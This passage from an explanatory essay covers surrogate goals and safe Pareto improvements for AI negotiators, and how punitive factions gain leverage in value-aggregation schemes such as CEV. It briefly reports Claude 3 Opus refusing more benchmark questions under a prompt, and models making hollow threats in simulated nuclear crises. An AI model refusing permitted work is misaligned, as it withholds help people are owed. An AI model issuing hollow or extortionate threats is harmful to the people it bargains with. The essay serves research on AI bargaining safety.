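A method could pass the main test by making a model give in to anything that sounds like a threat, which would let anyone extort concessions by threatening to waste money on pizzas. Fine-tuned models and the three-step procedure generally avoided this problem, while the prompt's effect varied by model.

The opposite worry is that the agent will start protecting money from fire when nobody is threatening anyone. For example, it might campaign against artists who burn banknotes to protest against capitalism. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 further scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and helped to filter. In 950 the fire was an accident, and in 266 somebody meant to burn the money. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one where a bush fire is "threatening" a house full of cash.

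The changes of 5 to 10 points in these scenarios are large enough to matter for an agent that handles many ordinary decisions. The cases of deliberate burning were unusual. By GPT-4's own classification, 72% of them involved performance art and 55% involved eccentric rich people, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave around more routine destruction of cash, such as a bank disposing of worn notes.

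Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether the methods made the models less capable. They used samples from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MATH, which consists of competition problems, along with all 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on the scores, but the prompt sometimes lowered them substantially. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the prompt, apparently because it refused more questions. The similarly capable GPT-4 didn't show this large drop.

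Two further tests measured changes in the models' honesty and values. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, only the prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. The other test measured whether the models agreed with statements typical of 22 personas, including ones that desire power or wealth. The three-step procedure left their answers unchanged, and the other methods had little effect.

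This second result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers drew 100 statements for each persona but kept only those that every combination of model and method had answered. That left 197 of the 2,200 statements, 45 of which concerned willingness to defer to experts. None concerned acquiring wealth, and only three concerned resistance to changing one's goals, which is particularly relevant to an agent that has just been given a new goal.

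### What the experiment leaves untested

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. Much more capable models have appeared since. A newer model might follow the simple prompt well enough to make the extra steps unnecessary, but the contrast between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 suggests that whether it does won't depend on general ability alone.

The scenarios also make the rewriting step easier than it often would be in practice. The ScamCo case describes the rumours and their cost before any threat arrives, so the model doesn't have to work out what ScamCo would otherwise have threatened. A real threatener might never reveal this, and might exaggerate the harm it could do. The dataset includes options for subtle or aggressive threats, and for threateners who argue that burning money should matter to the target, but the published results don't use them.

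In every scenario, the model can only give in or ignore the threat, but real targets have more choices. A business facing hostile advertisements might run advertisements of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A harmful threat may also draw in a third party who would take no interest in a surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much opponents extract with each kind of threat, which wouldn't require finding an equivalent for every response.

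In longer negotiations, the three-step procedure would also need a way to translate the model's replies back before the threatener saw them, because a model answering a text about rumours may mention rumours in its reply.

The experiment also has no opponent. The researchers decided which threat each model would face, so the results don't show whether a threatener would choose to burn money instead of doing harm. That choice would depend on whether the threatener believes in the surrogate goal and knows that only burning banknotes will work, not wasting money in other ways.

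Newer models have threatened each other in simulations, though without surrogate goals. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which models played opposing states and made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of these, or 27%. These figures don't show how often the threats worked, because some opponents might have de-escalated anyway.

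The models in these crises judged each other's threats partly by what the threatener had already shown it would do. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, and some were hollow because its actions had been much milder than its words. Claude made far fewer threats and its actions matched them more closely, but de-escalation followed only 29% of them, about the same as GPT-5.2's 27%.

If models judge the targets of their threats by ordinary behaviour, they may find it hard to believe that a target has a surrogate goal, since a well-designed one barely affects that behaviour. A developer could instead show opponents the code of a three-step procedure for implementing the goal. But opponents would also need to know that the agent they faced was running the procedure, and that nobody would switch it off after a threat was made.

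### Would models choose these methods themselves?

Oesterheld and colleagues added the surrogate goal from outside. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing how models handle SPIs on their own. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how he plans to run such tests and what he would count as a clear failure.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find mistakes that don't depend on disputed theory. For instance, a model might read a correct definition of an SPI and then misclassify an example, or treat a question that experts still dispute as settled. It might also make a high-stakes commitment without looking into alternatives, despite having the time and tools. The tests are meant to start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more realistic simulations.

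According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). It was also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs, but had very few people to do the work. The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it doesn't know how well findings about current models will apply to later ones.

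The benchmark is meant to show which parts of SPI research the Center can safely hand over to AI systems. Its planned tasks include finding errors in theoretical claims, proving results, and telling important objections from ones that only look plausible. The Center intends to keep it internal for now, partly because AI companies could use it to train models in general conceptual reasoning, which might also have harmful uses.

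## How a punitive faction gains leverage when values are combined

Methods like those used to bargain over money, markets and territory can also combine many people's values into a single plan, for example when they must decide what a very powerful AI system should do. A punitive faction among them wants others to suffer whether or not it gains anything else, so by Schelling's test it makes no threat. It can still gain leverage, and how much depends largely on what the procedure assumes will happen if the parties don't agree.

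### A parliament of moral views

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched a "parliamentary model" for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the person should do.

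In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie. She gives 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. She would order the pie if she followed the most likely theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

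The delegates compromise because of the way they expect the vote to work:

1. They negotiate, and may trade votes or propose new options.
2. They vote in the belief that a lottery will decide the result, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning.
3. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

Because the delegates believe the lottery will decide the outcome, even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small minorities. The last step prevents a very unpopular option from winning by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know about it.

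If the negotiations fail, each delegate will vote for its own favourite and expect the lottery to pick one of those favourites. Their disagreement point is therefore a random dictator. Newberry and Ord avoid that name for their voting rule because delegates who have struck a deal may vote for a compromise instead.

### Nash bargaining between moral views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the negotiations with a formula, a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the option or lottery a that maximises

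(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ(a) and dᵢ are the values of a and of the disagreement point according to theory i, and pᵢ is the theory's probability. If we split one theory into two identical copies, their weights add up to the original weight, so the result stays the same. So if we combine the values of people instead of theories, giving everyone an equal weight is the same as weighting each like-minded group by its size.

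When people bargain, there is usually some fact about what would happen without a deal. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so somebody has to choose this disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention several candidates, including the worst available outcome for each theory, a random dictator, and doing nothing, but they don't settle on one.

The choice can reverse the result. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues for giving everyone a say in the long-term future, as in a real-life moral parliament. A commenter on this proposal, who had worked on dividing budgets between worldviews, gave an example with two options. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first worldview and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 to the first and 6 to the second. The first worldview cares about suffering everywhere,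 so its worst possible outcome is 10,000 below the status quo. The second cares mainly about its own locality, so its worst possible outcome is only 2 below.

| Baseline | Product for option A | Product for option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 × 10 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | B |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 × 12 = 120,024 | 10,004 × 8 = 80,032 | A |

The options are the same in both rows, but the Nash solution responds to proportional changes in each side's gain. Moving from B to A halves the first worldview's gain when gains are measured from the status quo, but reduces it by only 0.02% when they are measured from the worst outcome, so the first worldview's loss then counts for very little. The worse the baseline is for a party, the less influence that party has over the choice among the other options.

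The commenter's team first used a baseline in which each worldview spends its own share of the budget. This left little room for compromise, because each worldview often had options that suited it particularly well. A neutral baseline of zero did produce compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred to keep their own share.

### Cederborg's argument

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what an extremely advanced AI system should do. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky describes it roughly as doing what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control. The system would act where these idealised wishes agree, for example to avoid extinction, which nearly everyone might want. It needn't impose one pizza topping on people who want different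 ones.

Yudkowsky doesn't intend CEV to be a simple majority vote. He refers to Bostrom's parliament, in which a small group can use most of its influence on the issue it cares about most. Supporters of animal rights could then protect animals without seizing control of the process, since most other people would gain little from hurting animals.

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, points out that the same feature helps people whose strongest wish is to hurt others. His argument runs as follows:

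1. Every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. A few people are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want them to suffer as much as possible.
2. The fanatics' delegates believe that a lottery will decide the vote, so by voting for the maximum punishment they can give it a small chance of happening.
3. They would exchange that small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
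4. The heretics' delegates believe in the lottery too. They can remove the chance of the maximum punishment only by offering the fanatics something they like better.
5. If the maximum punishment is bad enough, most of the heretics' delegates will agree to vote for the lesser one, which then wins.

The lesser punishment could still be appalling. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed to make the heretic care about them as much as possible, and torments those minds for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The delegates will accept this as long as the AI can devise a far worse punishment. This outcome requires no malfunction. The fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer, so they are not bluffing.

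Cederborg's disagreement point is the random dictator that the delegates expect if the talks break down. In fact the votes would be counted, so a good world backed by 99% of the delegates would win and the fanatics would get nothing. The fanatics' leverage comes entirely from the delegates' belief in a lottery that never takes place, and a majority that knew the true rule could ignore them.

Cederborg accepts that his argument doesn't work without this feature, but notes that removing it would let even a narrow majority do whatever it liked to everyone else. He develops this point in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) for rules that always select an option able to beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If a united 51% thought it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, any AI that followed such a rule would hurt them that much.

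In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg had given more than sufficient reason not to use a random-dictator baseline. He supposes that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to everyone else. This is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would rather give up the whole future than face the lottery.

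This calculation gives the most the faction could demand. The faction also has something to gain from a deal, because without one it expects to get its way only 1% of the time. Cederborg and Yudkowsky describe cases in which it captures nearly all the benefit of avoiding the lottery, but the parliamentary model doesn't specify how the delegates divide that benefit. We need a specific bargaining rule to calculate how much the faction would get.

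### What a faction of 1% could obtain

The following example uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any of these authors. A majority of 99% and a punitive faction of 1% must choose among three worlds or a lottery over them.

| World | Value to the majority | Value to the faction |
|---|---|---|
| Good world | 1 | 0 |
| Mild punishment | −5 | 0.8 |
| Severe punishment | −1,000 | 1 |

Each group's favourite is its own, so a random dictator would produce the good world 99% of the time and the severe punishment 1% of the time. The baseline is therefore worth

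- 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 to the majority
- 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to the faction

Suppose the groups agree on a lottery that gives the mild punishment with probability q and the good world otherwise. The majority gains 10.01 − 6q over the baseline, and the faction gains 0.8q − 0.01. The faction will accept any q above 1.25%, while the majority would rather accept the mild punishment for certain than have no deal. (Neither Nash solution includes any chance of the severe punishment, which would give the faction only 0.2 more than the mild one and cost the majority another 995.)

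If each group's weight is its share of the population, the Nash solution maximises

(10.01 − 6q)^0.99 × (0.8q − 0.01)^0.01

The maximum is at q = 0.029, so people have about a 3% chance of suffering the mild punishment. If the two groups bargain as equals regardless of size, perhaps because each sends one negotiator, the exponents disappear and q rises to 0.84, which makes punishment almost 30 times as likely.

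Weighting by population doesn't protect the majority if the severe punishment is bad enough. Suppose that punishment is worth −1,000,000 to the majority, and nothing else changes. The baseline falls to −9,999.01, so the majority gains about 10,000 from any deal. The 6 it loses by accepting the mild punishment is trivial by comparison.

| Value of severe punishment to the majority | Chance of mild punishment, weighted by population | Chance of mild punishment, groups as equals |
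|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3% | 84% |
| −10,000 | 18% | 100% |
| −30,000 | 51% | 100% |
| −1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The faction is the same size in every row and values each world exactly as before. It gains only because the majority has more to fear. Under the weighted rule, the mild punishment becomes certain once the severe one is worth less than about −59,000 to the majority. This agrees with a general result from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who show that an improbable theory can get its way entirely if the disagreement point is bad enough for its more probable rival. They leave it to the reader to decide how far this counts against the Nash approach. (The ROSE value gives no credit for the power to destroy, but its authors designed it for strategic bargainers.)

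The example also shows how the choice of baseline matters. The next table returns to a severe punishment worth −1,000.

| Baseline | Its value to the majority and the faction | Chance of mild punishment, weighted | Chance of mild punishment, as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome that both value at 0 | 0, 0 | 0.2% | 8% |
| Random dictator | −9.01, 0.01 | 3% | 84% |
| The worst outcome for each group | −1,000, 0 | 100% | 100% |

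Starting from each group's worst outcome is even more dangerous than starting from a random dictator, because the majority then bargains as though the severe punishment were certain. The neutral baseline greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the Nash solution gives each party some gain whenever possible, and in this example the faction gains only if others suffer.

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the hidden plurality rule would cancel small concessions to the faction and turn large ones into complete victories. Suppose the delegates reach the weighted Nash solution by dividing their votes between the two worlds in the same proportions. If they cast 3% of their votes for the mild punishment, the good world wins the final count and nobody suffers. If they cast more than half their votes for it, which happens when the severe punishment is worth less than about −29,000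 to the majority, the mild punishment is certain.

### Replies to the argument

Yudkowsky's idealisation might remove the desire to punish. He gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Cederborg assumes that at least a few people would still want others to suffer after learning all the facts and hearing all the arguments. Nobody knows how many would, but judging by the tables, even a very small number could matter if what they want is terrible enough.

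Idealisation could also make some people more punitive. Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who sound alike in any political debate. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff mainly wants other people to have the right morality, and he is tolerant only because he assumes they would agree with him if they were better informed. If he learns that many of them would still choose to eat meat after full reflection, he will want them punished. In a parliament that rewards the desire to hurt, one Jeff would have more influence than many Todds.

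A commenter objects that the argument resembles Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts a payment by describing an enormous but very unlikely harm. If there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for a person, the maximum punishment and Cederborg's lesser one are about equally bad. The heretics then have little reason to accept a large chance of the lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the maximum one.

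Cederborg replies that a chance of one in 100, or even one in 1,000, is too large to count as Pascal's mugging. He also expects the two punishments to differ greatly, because a heretic can at least comprehend the lesser one, while a far more intelligent mind would design the maximum punishment to horrify that particular heretic.

We can make the disagreement more precise. The majority prefers a compromise to the lottery only if

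loss from the compromise < faction's share × loss from the severe punishment

where both losses are measured from the good world. In the first version of the example, the majority loses 6 by accepting the mild punishment, which is less than 1% of 1,001. If the worst possible outcome were only as bad as the good world is good, so that it was worth −1, a 1% faction could never make the majority accept a loss of more than 0.02. If the limit were −1,000,000, the faction could make it accept a loss of up to about 10,000. The commenter's objection therefore succeeds if the limit is low. The mere existence of a limit isn't enough.

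Cederborg offers two variations that don't depend on comparing extreme punishments. In one, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics agree to spare them if they vote to hurt the other half as much as possible, within certain limits. If the fanatics are 1% of the population and the willing converts are 49.5%, this coalition has 50.5% of the votes, so it would also win under the plurality rule.

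In the other variation, Steve wants everyone else to be punished but will accept a bonus instead, such as extra resources or more influence over distant galaxies. Nobody suffers, but the more cruelty Steve wants, the larger his bonus. By the inequality above, doubling the loss others fear from him also doubles the most they would give up to avoid it. This is close to extortion in its effects, although Steve need not have adopted his preferences as a bargaining tactic. It also gives others a reason to cultivate or fake such preferences, if they can do so before the procedure examines them.

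The commenter who raised Pascal's mugging also thinks the parliamentary design is probably wrong, even if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, because nobody should gain by trying to hurt others. But a rule that ignores threats wouldn't be enough, because Steve and the fanatics don't make any. An adequate rule would have to discount some sincere preferences or change the baseline.

### Threats in bargains over the future

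*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, considers a similar danger without assuming a formal parliament. MacAskill and Moorhouse are hopeful about moral trade, in which groups with different values each give up what they care about less for what they care about more. For example, people with fairly ordinary values might take the Milky Way, while a smaller group of utilitarians takes the other reachable galaxies. Each group could then get almost everything it wants.

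Threats could undo these gains. In one of their examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Alice is an ordinary threatener who has no interest in the harm itself, and it occurs only if the bargaining fails. Cederborg's fanatics want the harm, and they get it when the bargaining succeeds.

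MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much damage a few executed threats could do. Suppose that 1% of all resources go into carrying them out:

- If harms and benefits of equal size count equally, the value of the future falls from 1 to 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.
- If the harms count 100 times as much, it falls to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the future is worse than nothing.

The second result has the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's example, with 1% of resources in place of a 1% chance of becoming dictator. Harms might weigh this heavily because suffering matters more than happiness, or because suffering takes fewer resources to produce. On some other views, the future can contain only a limited amount of good but an unlimited amount of bad, and no amount of good makes up for the bad. Executed threats would be especially damaging on these views.

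Alice could also threaten to withhold something good. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less worried about this, because a threatener can usually exert more pressure with the same resources by threatening harm than by threatening to withhold a benefit. They add that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats. Such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

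They conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent destructive threats, even if doing so has drawbacks, though they say they haven't studied the subject in depth. They also doubt that a legal system acceptable to everyone could reliably prevent such threats. Existing laws against blackmail and duress still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests that it may be hard to define objectively which threats to prohibit.

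Like the commenter on deep democracy, MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that the result of a bargain depends on what would happen without one. They add that this no-deal outcome can change over time, along with the distribution of power. A group that is harmless today might later acquire the means to do enormous damage. If the baseline is the actual no-deal outcome, that group's share could grow even if its numbers and values stayed the same.

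## Do the defences work between human factions?

A threatener wants a concession and would rather not do harm, whereas a sincere punitive faction wants the harm itself, perhaps more than anything else. Refusal policies, the ROSE value, surrogate goals and SPIs all come from work on threateners. The closest that work comes to the problem of combining values is the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of two AI agents bargaining over a successor's values, in which neither agent wants the other to suffer. Applying the defences to punitive factions therefore relies largely on inference. The arguments and calculations about factions here are new and untested unless attributed to a named author.

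Some factions only pretend to want others punished, because they hope to win concessions in return for stopping. In a note quoted under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Yudkowsky uses the word "spoilants" for agents who want to frustrate other people's goals "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic". Schelling's test can in principle tell the two apart, because only the sincere faction would still punish others if no concession were possible.

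### Refusing to deal

Suppose the majority of 99% and the faction of 1% bargain with a random-dictator lottery as the fallback, and a severe punishment is worth −1,000 to the majority. The faction offers to give up its claim to punish in return for a bonus worth −2 to the majority. If the faction is strategic and only pretends to want the punishment, the majority can safely refuse, because the faction would have no reason to punish anyone if it won the lottery. A faction that expects a refusal gains nothing by pretending.

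If the faction is sincere, refusal leaves a 1% chance of the severe punishment, which gives the majority an expected loss of 10.01 compared with the good world. The majority may be unable to tell sincere factions from strategic ones. Let s be the share that are sincere, and assume the strategic ones stop asking once they know the majority will refuse. Refusing then has an expected loss of 10.01s, while giving in has a loss of 2, so refusing is better only if s is below about 20%. If the severe punishment is valued at −1,000,000, s must be below 0.02%, or one faction in 5,000.

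Some people might also cultivate real hatred because they expect to gain from it. Refusal no longer deters them once the hatred is real, so the majority would have to announce its policy before people start cultivating it. Alternatively, the procedure could use people's values from before anyone knew its rules, but it would then ignore later changes of mind that were made for good reasons.

Reflection may not change sincere factions either. A commenter on Cederborg's post guesses that nobody would want to torture others forever after thinking it through, but *David Althaus's Shortform* argues that fanatical ideologies explicitly forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil, so their followers would plausibly resist idealisation even during a long period of reflection. Althaus expects the same of malevolent people who endorse their own malevolence.

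### Exaggerating for advantage

Economists have studied a milder kind of pretence, in which people who are dividing goods misstate their preferences. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, examined this under the Nash solution. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarises their finding that if everyone knows which bundles of goods each party prefers, each party does best to claim as little risk aversion as it credibly can, whatever the other does.

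This works because the Nash solution gives less to a party that is more afraid of ending up with nothing. Two people dividing 10 units get 5 each if both value every unit equally. If one of them values x units at √x, she gets only 3.33, so she would do better to pretend that she values every unit equally. When both pretend this and there is only one good to divide, they split it equally.

In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) let people misstate which goods they prefer as well. He proved that, for a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash solution, when everyone misreports strategically, they can get the division a market would produce if all had equal incomes. Lying can therefore be fairly harmless, but these models assume that each party cares only about its own goods.

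A plan that everyone must live under is more like a public good, such as a park, which people share rather than divide. Kıbrıs found that misreporting can lead to an inefficient deal when people bargain over such goods, although the example uses a rather artificial bargaining rule.

A punitive faction can gain much more by lying. In the majority and faction example, the faction really values the mild punishment at 0.8, on a scale where the good world is 0 and the severe punishment is 1. Suppose the faction claims that the mild punishment is hardly better than none.

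| Value the faction reports for the mild punishment | Chance of mild punishment, weighted by population | Chance of mild punishment, groups as equals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the truth) | 3% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 93% |
| 0.02 | 51% | 100% |

In the last row, the faction claims that a 2% chance of the severe punishment is as good as the mild one for certain. This is a much more extreme version of hiding one's caution. Gómez, in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, notes that the result about dividing goods depends on allowing only risk-averse reports, and a procedure that compares whole worlds has no obvious reason to impose that limit. The majority can lie too. If it claimed that the severe punishment was worth only −100 to it, an otherwise honest faction would get a 1.4% chance of the mild punishment under the weighted rule.

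A procedure that could read people's values directly would prevent such lies. It would still reward people who had really acquired extreme tastes.

### A baseline in which nobody may punish

Unlike the target of a threat, the designers of a procedure can choose the disagreement point, and they can rule that nobody may punish anybody if the groups fail to agree. This neutral baseline keeps the chance of the mild punishment at 0.2% under the weighted rule and 8% between equals, however terrible the severe punishment is. The figures also stay the same if the faction claims to value the mild punishment at 0.02 instead of 0.8, so it gains nothing by misstating its preferences in this way.

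Baumann also mentions a proposal by Stuart Armstrong to make threats smaller by cutting off an agent's utility function at a certain level. A designer could do this to the majority's values. If everything worse than −10 counts as −10, the faction gets only a 1.3% chance of the mild punishment under the weighted rule, or 1.5% between equals, even with a random-dictator baseline.

But setting the limit too high is dangerous. If everything worse than −6 counts as −6, the severe punishment appears only slightly worse than the mild one. The procedure then ranks a 1% chance of the severe punishment as the best deal, and this is the lottery the majority wanted to escape.

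### Leaving out the wish to hurt

Even a neutral baseline leaves the faction some chance of getting its way, so designers could go further and ignore its wish to punish. The economist John Harsanyi defended this step within utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. He would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if people still felt them after careful and well-informed thought. In his view, our duties to others rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Harsanyi still regarded the sadist as a member of the moral community and would count his other wishes.

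In the example, this makes the faction value all three worlds equally, so the good world is chosen. It would also remove the bonus Cederborg's Steve gets for not having others punished.

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from the problem that a theory concerned only with satisfying wants doesn't distinguish a starving person's meal from a sadist's pleasure. He compares two remedies. Rights are output filters, which rule out certain options however much people want them. Laundering is an input filter, which excludes certain preferences before they are added up. Goodin argues that we need input filters because a government that officially counts a wish to degrade people disrespects them even if it never acts on the wish.

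Input filters have a further advantage when the AI system is very powerful. A list of rights covers only the harms its writers thought of, and Cederborg warns that a superintelligent system trying to hurt someone would find clever ways to harm whatever that person cares about. An input filter removes the system's motive to look for those ways. Goodin sees output filters as a useful second line of defence, and they would also help if the input filter missed a disguised hostile preference.

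Goodin tries to justify laundering by appealing to people's own preferences. For instance, they might agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same. But he admits that a majority may never need the forbearance of some permanent minorities, so this bargain doesn't explain why the majority should protect them. A fanatic may also reject the bargain because he thinks tolerating heretics is wrong.

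Goodin also argues that sadists who enjoy humiliating people find kicking a man more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so their own wishes imply that public policy should uphold that dignity. This argument applies only to people who want to humiliate others, and gives no reason to ignore the wishes of someone who simply wants others to be in pain.

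People also launder their own preferences when they decide things in public. Goodin cites observations of village meetings in Thailand, where villagers gave more weight to the good of the community after discussion than they had said they would beforehand. He rightly doesn't expect this to remove what he calls "principled malevolence". A fanatic who thinks punishing heretics is a public duty has no reason to keep quiet about it in a meeting.

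Cederborg proposes a narrower filter. A preference about a particular person would count only if it showed concern for her well-being, or if she would approve of counting it. He thinks almost everyone should reject an AI design that gives people no meaningful influence over which preferences about them the system adopts. But he says such influence is far from enough to make a design safe, and that it will often be unclear whether a design provides it.

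### Who decides, and who accepts the decision?

All these filters need someone to separate hostile wishes from legitimate ones. Many people want murderers to go to prison. If this wish is meant to protect the public, it should count. If it is about retribution, Harsanyi's test might exclude it, and so might Cederborg's, since few murderers would approve. A wish for a more equal society can also look like envy to those who would lose by it. Harsanyi admitted there was no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. A majority that controlled the definition of legitimacy could use it to silence its opponents.

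A commenter on Cederborg's post argues that the more morality designers build into a procedure, the harder it becomes for people to agree on it, and that a war over which morality to build in could be catastrophic. The commenter still thinks fanatics are unpopular enough for everyone else to exclude them safely.

That may be true of a weak faction, but a faction with real power can reject the procedure. If it could seize control and impose the severe punishment with probability w, fighting would be worth w to it, ignoring the costs of the struggle. Under the neutral baseline, the weighted Nash solution gives the faction only 0.0013, so it would rather fight if it had more than about one chance in 750 of winning. If the two groups bargain as equals, it gets 0.067 and would fight if it had more than one chance in 15. If the procedure leaves out its punitive wishes, it gets 0 and prefers to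 fight however slim its chances are. If w is 1%, the majority again faces the random-dictator lottery, now because of the balance of power rather than a rule that somebody chose.

Another commenter argues more generally that any proposal has to appeal to powerful groups, such as states with large militaries, more than acting without a deal would. A strong party may prefer to coerce or even kill those who disagree with it. The balance of power can also shift during talks, so a party may delay, or sign a deal it intends to break later. Designers can therefore impose a harmless baseline only on factions that can't do better by force.

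### The ROSE value when Bob enjoys the harm

The ROSE value ignores a party's power to destroy when that party gains nothing from the destruction. The earlier game, in which Alice can only pay and Bob chooses an action, shows what changes when the party does gain. Payoffs are in money, with Alice's first. Bob's ordinary actions give either 0 and 4 or 10 and 2. His harmful action costs Alice 100, and the table varies how much he enjoys it.

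| What the harmful action is worth to Bob | ROSE: Alice, Bob | CoCo: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 4 | −44, 56 |
| 5 | 7, 5 | −46.5, 58.5 |
| 50 | −38, 50 | −69, 81 |
| 120 | −100, 120 | −100, 120 |

When the harmful action is worth 5 to Bob, it becomes his favourite. Alice pays him 3 to choose the action worth 10 to her and 2 to him instead, which leaves her with 7 and him with 5. When the harmful action is worth 50 to him, she has to pay 48 and ends up at −38. Under ROSE, Bob's leverage depends on how much the harmful action is worth to him and not on how much it harms her, so these values would be the same if she lost 1,000 from it instead of 100. Under CoCo, that change would lower her value in the third row from −69 to −519.

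In the last row, Alice pays nothing and Bob carries out the harmful action. ROSE selects this outcome because Bob enjoys the action so much that it produces the largest total, which happens whenever the action is worth more than 112 to him. ROSE therefore gives Alice no protection against a fanatic who would refuse any payment, since his price is in effect unlimited.

ROSE also gives Bob a reason to exaggerate how much he enjoys the harm. Suppose he doesn't enjoy it but claims it is worth 111 to him. Alice would have to pay him 109, leaving her with −99 and him with 111. If he claimed more than 112, the rule would require him to carry out the harm, and he would get nothing. This version of Bob is an ordinary threatener. If Alice refuses to pay, he does better by taking the action worth 4 to him, so refusal works unless he has committed himself to the threat.

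When the parties can't pay each other, ROSE offers some protection at first. Suppose the majority and the faction bargain as equals, with a random dictator as the fallback if they don't agree, and the severe punishment is worth −1,000. The only ROSE point then gives a 51% chance of the mild punishment, compared with 84% under the Nash solution.

If the severe punishment is worth −1,000,000, the 51% chance is still a ROSE point, but there are two others. One makes the mild punishment certain, and the other adds a 0.5% chance of the severe one. The baseline is now so bad for the majority that the faction could demand some severe punishment without the majority walking away. Since the faction would enjoy this, its ability to demand it counts in its favour under ROSE.

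### Harmless substitutes

Whether a surrogate goal could divert a sincere faction depends on what that faction wants. Yudkowsky's spoilants include agents who want to invert other people's preferences, whatever those are. If the majority came to dread platinum spheres as much as torture, a faction of such agents might be just as happy to make spheres. The majority themselves would have to dread the spheres, not just their representatives, because the faction wants to frustrate the people themselves. A faction that specifically wants heretics to suffer would not accept spheres as a substitute.

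Such a faction needs a substitute that appeals to it, such as burning its enemies in effigy or watching a staged punishment in which nobody is hurt. Suppose a staged punishment lowers the majority's payoff by 0.1 compared with the good world, and the faction values it at 0.8, the same as the real mild punishment. Replacing the real punishment with the staged one is then a strict Pareto improvement, because the faction is no worse off and the majority gets 0.9 instead of −5.

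If the faction values the staged punishment at only 0.4, a one-for-one exchange would leave it worse off, but the procedure could compensate by offering the substitute more often. Under the weighted rule, a 5.8% chance of staged punishment is worth as much to the faction as a 2.9% chance of real punishment, and the switch reduces the majority's loss from 0.17 to less than 0.01. Between equals, the faction already expects an 84% chance of real punishment, so the chance of staged punishment can't be raised enough to replace it fully. The faction would still require a 68% chance of real punishment, with the staged version the rest of the time. The substitute achieves nothing if the faction sees no value in staging.

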